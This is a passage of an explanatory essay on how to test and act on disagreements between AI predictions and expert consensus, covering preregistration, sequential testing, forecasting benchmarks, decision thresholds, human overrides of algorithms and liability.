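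The dispute over these crystals is partly about what counts as a discovery. DeepMind's calculations may be correct about which ordered crystals would be stable even if Leeman and colleagues are correct about what was in the A-Lab's samples. To refute Leeman and colleagues, somebody would have to show, perhaps with a more sensitive measurement, that a particular sample contained the ordered crystal, rather than count more predictions.

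Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but nobody had established what the system does. Biologists can search DNA sequences to check whether the genes for such a system exist and whether anyone has described them before. Learning its function is much slower, because biologists have to make the enzymes, guess which substances the enzymes act on, and test each guess. A failed test may mean only that they chose the wrong substance. A person can therefore accept that the enzymes exist and still wait for an experiment before believing any account of what they do.

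## Registering predictions before the outcome is known

Even a good experiment may not end a dispute if each side can explain away the result. Registered predictions make this harder, because before anyone knows the result, both sides have to record what they expect, how confident they are and how to score the outcome.

Take the earlier example of an AI that predicts an interaction between two drugs, against established pharmacology. Suppose the drugs are an antibiotic and a heart drug. The AI's supporters and the pharmacologists could test the claim in seven steps:

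1. Agree on the wording of the claim. "The drugs interact" is too vague, but "the antibiotic slows the breakdown of the heart drug" is clear enough to test.
2. Find an observation on which the two sides differ. If the AI is right, the level of the heart drug in the blood should be at least 50% higher in volunteers who take both drugs. The pharmacologists expect almost no rise.
3. Record each side's probability of that result, say 80% for the AI and 10% for the pharmacologists. With only a "yes" and a "no", the losing side could later claim that it was never very sure.
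4. Save the AI's exact version, prompt and settings, and any documents it could read. Decide how many times to run it and how to combine the answers, or someone can keep asking until they get an answer they like.
5. Choose a scoring rule, such as the Brier score, and an adjudicator who doesn't know which side made which prediction. Agree which data to discard, for example from volunteers who missed a dose.
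6. Decide when to stop. Otherwise, whichever side is ahead will want to stop, and the other side will want more data.
7. Publish every result, including those of abandoned tests.

Saving the version matters because models with similar names can perform very differently. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked two OpenAI models and 119 human experts to forecast the effects in a large behavioural experiment. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts as a group and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. A registration that named only "ChatGPT" wouldn't have shown which of the two models made the prediction.

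Predictions are hard to word precisely. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had language models turn the published plans of 39 economics papers into 14,103 forecasting questions. Most of the questions didn't correspond to exactly one number in the finished papers. The two sides in a dispute should therefore make sure someone has promised to measure and report the exact quantity they are forecasting.

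### Why prediction counts for more than hindsight

Philosophers use "accommodation" to mean fitting a theory to already known facts. They have long argued about whether a successful prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a nineteenth-century dispute between William Whewell, who thought a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by luck, and John Stuart Mill, who thought such successes impressed only "the ignorant vulgar".

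There is a good argument for Mill's view. Whether a theory fits some data is a matter of logic, so it doesn't depend on when somebody wrote the theory down. John Maynard Keynes thought prediction seems special because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis more credible.

The philosopher Patrick Maher answered with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 tosses match her list. Both now have the same theory and the same data, but it is much more reasonable to trust her prediction of heads. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 600 billion billion billion, so she almost certainly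 has a reliable way of predicting them, while the first person has given no sign of having one.

The objection is right that timing doesn't change how well a theory fits the data. But timing is evidence about how good the predictor's method is, and people in a dispute with an AI usually want to know how good its method is.

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober argue that predicting an outcome in advance adds nothing when we can compare two theories' fit and simplicity directly. It helps when we don't know how somebody built a theory, because the theory may be overfitted, meaning that it matches accidents in the old data as well as the real pattern. Nobody can read a neural network's method from its billions of adjustable numbers, so successful advance predictions are especially informative about AI.

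Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, explains the value of prediction through severe tests. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed if it were false. Her example of a weak test is a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some features and traits were likely to correlate by chance. If an AI tests 20 independent links at the usual 5% threshold and none is real, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears real. If it must name one link in advance, that chance is 5%.

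Mayo thinks accommodation can sometimes support a claim. If you calculate a class's average test score from the students' scores, you have built the claim from the data, but the average could hardly fit those scores if it were wrong. Similarly, an AI that has correctly added up a hospital's records doesn't need to have predicted the total beforehand.

Publicly registering a prediction also gives scientists a motive to produce the result they predicted. The encyclopedia cites Dellsén's argument that they are therefore less likely to have manipulated data that they only explained afterward. This is a good reason to keep the people who made the predictions away from the measurements.

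### Counting wins with Wald's test

The drug study would settle only one dispute. Suppose the AI disagrees with the pharmacologists about dozens of drug pairs, and a hospital wants to know how far to trust it on pairs nobody has tested.

An ordinary significance test assumes that researchers fixed the number of cases in advance. If they check the results after every case and stop as soon as the difference seems significant, they will too often mistake luck for a real difference. The statistician Abraham Wald designed a sequential test, originally for inspecting factory goods, that allows checking after every case. He and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average to decide between the two hypotheses being tested.

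Let the two hypotheses be that the AI is right in 70% of disputed cases and that it is right in 30%. A win for the AI is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so each win multiplies the odds in the AI's favour by 7/3. Each loss divides them by 7/3. Wins and losses cancel, which leaves

new odds = prior odds × (7/3)^(wins − losses).

A pharmacologist who gives the AI a 10% chance of being the better side has prior odds of 1 to 9. A six-win lead for the AI multiplies those odds by 161, to about 18 to 1, which is a credence of about 95%.

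| Prior credence in the AI | Prior odds | Net wins needed for about 18 to 1 or better | New odds | Average number of disputes if the AI wins 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 | 30 to 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 6 | 18 to 1 | 15 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9 | 21 to 1 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 12 | 26 to 1 | 30 |

A stronger prior for the consensus raises the required lead only slowly. Someone who starts at 0.1% instead of 10% needs a lead of 12 rather than 6. People who disagree strongly about the AI can therefore agree on a test that would persuade them all, if there are a few dozen disputes to check.

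The test also needs a point at which the experts win. Suppose the pharmacologist stops when the AI is six ahead or three behind. Her odds would be 1 to 114 if the AI fell three behind. If the AI is right 70% of the time, it will win the test 92% of the time, and the test will last about 13 disputes on average. If the AI is right 30% of the time, it will win less than 1% of the time, and the test will last about 7 disputes on average.

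The weakness is that the AI may be right in neither 70% nor 30% of disputes. If it is right in exactly half, it will still win this test one time in three. The formula also treats 60 wins and 54 losses like 6 wins and none, although 60 to 54 is close to even and should make everyone doubt both hypotheses. The two sides should therefore also set a maximum number of disputes, after which they accept that neither is clearly better. Ten drug pairs that all depend on one liver enzyme shouldn't count as ten disputes.

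An AI can beat the experts many times in a row because it has already seen the answers. Someone who gives the AI a 0.1% chance of being better than the experts and a 1% chance of having the answers in its training data should still think after 12 straight wins that the training data is the more likely explanation.

### Protein contests

The best precedent for testing computer predictions against experiments is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose shapes they have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. The organisers release only each protein's amino acid sequence. Teams submit predicted shapes by a deadline, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental shapes without knowing which team sent which prediction.

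The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures roughly how much of the predicted protein is in the right place. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. Its typical error in backbone position was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

AlphaFold's result was so good that the organisers worried about cheating. One of the test proteins was the one whose structure AlphaFold helped Andrei Lupas's group solve. Nobody could have leaked that structure because nobody had it yet, which is why an unsolved problem is a better safeguard against leaks than a promise of secrecy.

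### When both theories lose

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers with rival theories design a test together. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how a network influences itself, and that the relevant network is probably at the back of the brain.

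The two camps agreed on three sets of predictions, with rules for passing and failing. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan and appeared two years before the results. Researchers committed to neither theory then showed faces, objects and letters to 256 people while recording their brain activity with three methods. They developed the analysis on data from a third of the participants and ran the final tests on the rest.

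Both theories had some successes and some serious failures. The workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but it was mostly missing. The integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised while the image was visible, but they didn't.

Registration showed which claims had failed, but it didn't end the argument or make anyone give up a theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to name a winner and that workspace theorists published their own reading of the data. Ferrante and colleagues had pointed out that theorists could respond to bad results by changing which part of the brain they considered important while keeping the core of the theory.

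The two sides can reduce this problem by also registering how much each possible result would change their credence. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a newer collaboration that will combine the results of several experiments in a Bayesian comparison of the theories, so that a failed prediction counts against a theory by a definite amount. Disputes between an AI and experts would benefit from the same approach, since both may be wrong.

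### Language models against neuroscientists

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts published in 2023. Each question shows the real abstract beside a copy with the main result changed, for example from "increases" to "decreases". The models averaged 81.4% correct, and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Counting only the human answers with the highest self-rated expertise on each question raised the human score just to 66.2%.

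These averages imply that when a typical model and a typical neuroscientist disagree, the model is right at least 66% of the time, and 72% of the time if their errors are independent. The true figure is probably closer to 72%, because how hard a question was for models was only weakly related to how hard it was for people (a correlation of 0.15). A panel of neuroscientists might have done better than the individuals in this comparison.

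Luo and colleagues checked for leaked answers. The models showed no sign of having memorised the abstracts and did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in draft. A small model the researchers trained from scratch, without the test abstracts or any drafts, also beat the human experts.

There is more doubt about what BrainBench measures. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at it. The models may be recognising which abstract looks more like a typical neuroscience abstract. That is a real skill and takes more than spotting clumsy edits, because models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed. But a scientist planning an experiment doesn't have two finished abstracts to choose between. Luo and colleagues also tested the models on already published results and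 didn't preregister their own study.

### Predicting social science experiments

Social scientists have a better record of human forecasts. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast was quite informative. More confident forecasters were less accurate. Experts in a project's field were no more accurate than other people, so matching them is not an especially demanding test for an AI.

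In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and they remained strongly correlated with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted when its training data ended. It was less accurate on 606 effects from 15 very large studies, but still about as accurate as pooled expert forecasts.

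Correlation is a lenient way to score these forecasts, because a model that predicts every effect to be exactly twice its true size still gets a perfect correlation of 1. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* reports that GPT-4 and the human forecasters both overestimated effects about twofold. A government could use such forecasts to choose the more promising of two programmes, but they would badly mislead it about whether either was worth the money. The two sides in a dispute should agree on whether they are forecasting the direction or the size of an effect.

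The strongest test for leakage is in Vivalt's study, which uses experiments whose results first appeared in 2026. Vivalt gave each model only the study plans, without web access, and used papers released after its training data ended. She also required the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the studies she kept but some for studies she had excluded because results had appeared earlier, which suggests that the check works. By contrast, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the existing literature, which the model may have read about.

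OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between outcomes such as income and test scores. Most of the effects were small too, so it is fairer to compare Astra with simple forecasting rules. Its average squared error was 47% lower than from always predicting no effect, and 39% lower than from always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its lead over earlier models was much smaller.

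Vivalt compared the models with these simple rules, not with human experts. Her results show that a model can forecast the results of unpublished experiments without having seen them, but they don't show whether it would be right when economists disagree with it. Researchers could test this by collecting expert forecasts for the same plans, registering both sets before the results arrive, and scoring the forecasts for the effects on which the two sets differ most.

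### Where registration doesn't work

One result rarely settles a dispute between theories. Suppose an AI's theory of the economy implies an 80% chance of recession after a tax rise, and the economists' theory implies 30%. If a recession comes, the odds favoring the AI's theory over the economists' rise by a factor of 8/3. Odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, would become 8 to 27, or about 23%. Nobody can rerun the year to collect more results, though a single result can be decisive if one side was nearly certain and wrong.

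If the outcome is decades away, people have to make predictions about an earlier sign of it. For example, a claim that a food additive causes dementia after 40 years might imply changes in blood chemistry after two. But the test then also depends on the link between the early sign and the disease. Doctors prescribed the heart drugs that CAST tested because they expected that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent deaths. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but they increased deaths.

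Some forecasts change what happens. If an AI predicts that a bank will fail and customers believe it, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts a severe flu season and more people get vaccinated, the forecast may look wrong because it helped prevent illness. Sealed forecasts, which an adjudicator keeps secret until the outcome is known, avoid this problem. But it would be wrong to seal a warning that could save lives. In that case, the AI can register one forecast for what will happen if people act on the warning and another for if they don't, though only one of them will be tested.

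Registration also cannot settle a disagreement when both sides expect the same observations. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics means mostly expect the same results from every experiment they can do. Small differences are also hard to test, since it can take thousands of results to tell a forecast of 52% from one of 48%.

Finally, people can register predictions only on questions that someone will be able to answer, and those may be easier than the disputed one. CASP uses proteins whose shapes experiments can reveal, so it offers less evidence about floppy proteins that have no single shape. An AI that wins 20 disputes about common drugs may be much less reliable about a new class of drug. As with past records, it helps to score the hardest checkable questions separately.

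## What to do while the dispute is unsettled

When a patient may have a blood clot in her lung, her doctors have to decide that night whether to treat her. They can't wait for the results of twenty registered predictions, but they can choose sensibly even if they never find out whether the AI was right.

### A threshold for acting

Let p be the chance that the AI is right in this dispute. If the doctors follow the AI and it is wrong, the patient suffers a harm F, such as the side effects of needless treatment. If they ignore it and it is right, she suffers a harm M, such as an untreated clot. Following the AI has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of pM. Following is better when the first cost is smaller, which rearranges to

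p > F/(F + M).

If a missed clot is ten times as bad as needless treatment, the doctors should act on any alarm whose chance of being correct is above 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%.

The value of p should be how often the AI is right when it disagrees with experts in that kind of dispute. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the AI was right in 16% of the alarms that it alone raised. With the harms at ten to one, that is above the 9% threshold, so the doctors should act on these alarms even though most are wrong. For an all-clear the two harms change places, because following a wrong one means missing the disease, so the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. The AI was right in only 82% of the all-clears that it alone gave, so the doctors should disregard them even though most are right.

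The ratio of harms depends partly on the patient. In the embolism case that Pozzi and colleagues describe, the AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners and Dr Parker prefers monitoring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the full dose would cut the patient's chance of a dangerous clot from 4% to 1% and raise her chance of a serious bleed from 2% to 7%. Among 100 such patients, it would prevent 3 clots and cause 5 bleeds. The full dose is therefore worthwhile for a patient who thinks a dangerous clot is more than 5/3 times as bad as a serious bleed. The patient in this case has had bad experiences with blood thinners, so she might reasonably put the ratio lower and refuse.

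The formula covers only two options, and there are often more. Dr Parker could also prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues like this middle course because it gives some weight to the AI's output. But a compromise isn't automatically safer. If the short course caused most of the bleeds and prevented few of the clots, it would be worse than either of the original proposals. The doctor has to work out the expected harm of each option.

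### When to test again and when to wait

Another test is worth having only if the result could change what the doctors do. Suppose 16 of 100 patients flagged only by the AI have a clot, and a needless treatment counts as one unit of harm and a missed clot as ten. Treating everybody does 84 units of harm. A second test finds 90% of clots and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. If the doctors treat only the patients who test positive, they treat about 8 people needlessly and miss 1.6 clots on average, which does about 24 units of harm. The test prevents about 60 units of harm, so it is worth having if the test itself, including any delay, does less than 0.6 units of harm per patient.

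A test that finds only half of the clots would be useless here, even if it cleared healthy patients just as well. A patient who tested negative would still have a 9.6% chance of a clot. That is just above the threshold, so the doctors would treat her whatever the result.

No test can prevent more than the expected loss from choosing the better option without it. This loss is highest when p is exactly at the threshold, so doctors who are torn between two treatments have the most to gain from more information and should accept some expense and delay to get it. Sometimes they can avoid the delay by starting treatment at once and stopping if the test comes back negative.

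Waiting is more valuable when a choice is irreversible. Suppose an AI recommends removing a patient's kidney because of a tumour that the radiologists can't see, and a scan next month will settle the matter. The choice is between operating today and operating in a month if necessary. If the AI is right, waiting harms the patient only through one month of tumour growth. If D is that harm and F is the harm of losing a kidney needlessly, operating today is better only when the probability that the AI is right exceeds F/(F + D). If a month's delay is half as bad as losing a kidney needlessly, this threshold is 1/1.5, or 67%. By comparison, if the operation were available only today, and never treating the tumour were ten times as bad as losing a kidney needlessly, the threshold would be 9%.

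Waiting can also be irreversible. For example, a stroke patient loses brain tissue while her doctors argue, and no later treatment will bring it back. In that case D is nearly as large as M, and the threshold falls back toward the original one.

### When people overrule a statistical rule

Experts who override a system often believe they have information that it lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then reports that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would set the formula's prediction aside.

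The broken leg justifies overriding the forecast because it is strong evidence. A 90% chance that the professor goes out is odds of 9 to 1. If the news is 100 times as likely on nights when he stays at home as on nights when he goes out, the odds fall to 9 to 100, or about 8%. Most of what experts know about a case is much weaker evidence. If the doctor had reported a mild cold, and colds were twice as common on nights when the professor stays at home, the odds would be 9 to 2 and he would probably still go out.

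Human experts haven't done well against statistical rules. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared the two at predicting health and behaviour. The rules were clearly better in 63 studies, the experts were clearly better in 8, and the rest were about even. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the people, even though an interview might reveal something important that the rule leaves out, such as a broken leg. In 1989 Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who are free to make exceptions make too many of them.

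Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that if it had chosen which defendants to release, the city could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jailed up to about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates. These results are simulated, and nobody can observe what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing stricter judges with more lenient ones.

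*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines real decisions by bail judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation and override it. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that these judges used relevant private information more and reacted less to striking recent events.

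In a study of hiring at 15 companies, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who more often went against the results of a job test hired workers who left sooner. The managers may have cared about qualities other than how long people stayed, which weakens the evidence that they chose badly.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) reports that a study by Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people followed an algorithm too closely when they had valuable information that it lacked, and not closely enough when they had no such information.

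An override is therefore most credible when the expert can name a fact that the system did not have and that is much more common when the system is wrong. "I have seen many patients like this" doesn't meet that standard, since the system has probably seen more. A hospital could ask doctors to write down the fact before the outcome is known, then count how often each kind of reason justified the override. Without this count, nobody can tell which of the radiologists who rejected clot alarms resemble the best 10% of judges.

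None of these studies compares an algorithm with a consensus of experts. A judge who overrides a recommendation usually decides alone, and she may be tired or in a bad mood. But the studies are evidence against letting each professional override an algorithm at will on the assumption that she will know from experience when to do so.

### What clinical ethicists recommend

Some ethicists think a doctor should generally defer to an AI that contradicts her. Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that if the AI really is superior, a doctor who takes her epistemic duties seriously will align her verdict with the AI's. They fear this would undermine patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses with about equal confidence. They find deference reasonable because the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several expert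 clinicians and passed tests against them.

That is a decent argument against trusting one dermatologist, but a weaker one against trusting a consensus of dermatologists, because the algorithm may have learned their shared mistakes. Pozzi and colleagues object that deference also neglects what the patient says and what doctors know from experience. They are right about the patient, but the studies of overrides give some reason to put less weight on doctors' experience, at least for predictions whose accuracy can be measured.

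Laws and guidelines tend to stress the opposite power, that of overruling the AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output. Pozzi and colleagues point out that such rules rarely specify when a person should do so. They mention the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where staff overruled a computerised safety system in 2015 and five people were seriously hurt. One accident can't show how often overrides go wrong, but it does show that human control doesn't guarantee safety. The threshold gives a rule for when to override, provided that someone has estimated p.

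Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a compromise they call the rule of disagreement. A doctor may proceed if the AI confirms her diagnosis, but must consult another doctor if it contradicts her. They argue that two doctors can question each other's reasons, which neither can do with an opaque system, and that a human must be responsible for the result. In a later article, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that a doctor might avoid the second consultation by looking at the AI's answer first and fitting her own to it. They suggest software that responds only after she has given a diagnosis, which would also keep the two judgements independent.

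Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying too. The doctor and the AI may have reached the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. If every agreement also required a second doctor, the AI would save no time, and they think this may be a good reason to reject the rule.

Agreement between the AI and the expert proves less than it seems to, but that doesn't mean agreed cases deserve as much scrutiny as disputes. In the earlier example with independent errors, the expert was wrong in 68% of her disputes with the AI but in only 0.6% of the cases where they agreed, so a second opinion is far more likely to correct an error in a dispute. Agreement is less reassuring if the AI and the expert often make the same mistakes, but a second doctor with the same training may well make them too, so a hospital would do better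 to check a random sample of agreed cases against biopsies or later records.

Someone should check for an ordinary error before calling in another doctor. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, describe three breast-cancer patients. In the first case, the doctor has copied the patient's treatment history wrongly. In the second, the system has misread the images and reports late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. The third is the only case in which the doctor and the system disagree and neither has made an obvious mistake. Kempt and colleagues argue that the doctor should then make the final decision, because only she can take responsibility, but that she owes reasons for rejecting the AI's diagnosis just as she would for rejecting a colleague's.

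Pozzi and colleagues doubt that a second opinion would help in the embolism case, because treatment for a clot has to begin promptly and the second doctor might recommend a third treatment, such as drugs that dissolve the clot. They conclude that no standard protocol could suit every dispute. This is sensible for choices that depend on a patient's values. But without a protocol for repeated factual questions, such as whether a scan shows a clot, a hospital relies on each doctor's discretion, and most of the bail judges used their discretion badly.

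### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure very close to Kempt and Nagel's rule. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides. The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final choice.

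The researchers used ten existing datasets, with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Four datasets came from medicine (two on skin cancer and two on growths found during colonoscopies). The others covered deepfake videos, news headlines, fake hotel reviews, the tone of book and beer reviews, and whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the tie-breaks by combining the AI's answer on each case with the recorded answers of every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI.

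The tie-break was more accurate than the advised person in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain was largest for the people who did worst on their own, at 8 points, compared with 1.9 for the best performers. In 16 further comparisons, where people saw explanations along with the AI's advice, the tie-break was better in 11, about the same in 2 and worse in 3.

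All of the tie-break's advantage comes from how it handles disputes. From the rounded figures given earlier (only the AI was right in 21% of all cases, and only the first person in 13%), we can work out how often four policies would give the right answer in a dispute:

| Policy in a dispute | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 0% | 62% |
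| Let a second person decide | 71% | 47% | 62% |
| Let the first person decide after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 52% |
| Always keep the first person's answer | 0% | 100% | 38% |

People who received advice did badly because they mostly kept their own answers. They accepted good advice 34% of the time and bad advice 20% of the time, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart.

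On average, the second person adds no accuracy compared with always following the AI. In 100 disputes, the second person would correct about 18 of the AI's errors and overturn about 18 of its correct conclusions. Using a second person is also expensive, because 20% to 49% of cases needed one, depending on the dataset.

But the average covers large differences between tasks. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the procedure's accuracy when everyone's errors are independent. On the book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, it implies that the tie-break would be right about 95% of the time. On the fake hotel reviews, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, it implies about 70%, which is worse than the AI alone because the people were barely better than chance. In practice people and the AI make some of the same errors, so the 95% figure is probably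 too high. Still, a tie-break makes sense when people and the AI are about equally accurate, or when nobody knows which is better. Following the AI makes more sense when it is much more accurate.

The procedure's results also depend on who breaks the tie. When the second person was one of the best performers, the procedure beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was. When the second person was one of the worst, it did up to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. A hospital could let junior doctors make the first judgement and save its best specialist for the disputes.

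A second opinion can be useful even when it doesn't raise the number of right answers, because it helps show when the AI is more likely to be right. By the same rounded figures, the AI is right in 68% of disputes where the second person agrees with it and in about 50% of those where both people contradict it. If the threshold for following the AI is 60%, a hospital should follow it in the first group but not in the second. If the threshold is 9%, as for the clot alarms, the hospital should follow the AI in both groups, so the second opinion doesn't change the decision.

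These percentages may not carry over to a clinic. Many of the participants were members of the public, half the cases in several test sets were positive, and a real arbiter would know that the case was disputed. In the London breast-screening study, where arbiters did know, their decisions removed most of the AI's advantage in flagging cancers that doctors found later.

### Who gets the blame

The decision carries risks for the professional who makes it as well as for the patient. In 2019 Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out that American malpractice law generally protects a doctor who gives the accepted standard of care, even if an AI correctly recommended something else. A doctor who departs from that standard on an AI's advice and harms the patient may be liable. Following the consensus is therefore legally safer for her, whichever side is more likely to be right.

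Fear of a lawsuit can greatly raise a doctor's threshold for acting on an AI's alarm. Suppose a needless treatment does one unit of harm and a missed clot does ten, but the doctor also fears a lawsuit as much as five units of harm if she follows the AI and it is wrong. Her threshold rises from 1/11, or about 9%, to 6/16, or about 38%. She will ignore an alarm with a 16% chance of being right, although her patient would be better off if she acted on it.

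Luan and colleagues modelled how liability for discrimination affects doctors' use of AI. A 2024 US federal rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of clinical algorithms. In the model, the AI is less accurate for disadvantaged patients, and a doctor is liable if she follows a wrong recommendation for one of them. Moderate liability makes her consult the AI less often for these patients, so a rule meant to protect them can reduce their access to a useful tool. Greater liability can reverse this by pushing the developer to make the AI more accurate for them. The model leaves out malpractice and hasn't been checked against what doctors do, so it shows that these effects are possible but not how large they are.

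Fear of blame can also push people toward the AI. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. A doctor might likewise treat a patient needlessly because a record of ignoring the AI's alarm would look bad in court.

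A hospital can reduce both distortions by setting the threshold itself in advance and taking responsibility for bad outcomes when doctors follow it. Doctors would still need to be free to depart from it when a patient wants something different or when they know a decisive fact the AI didn't take into account.
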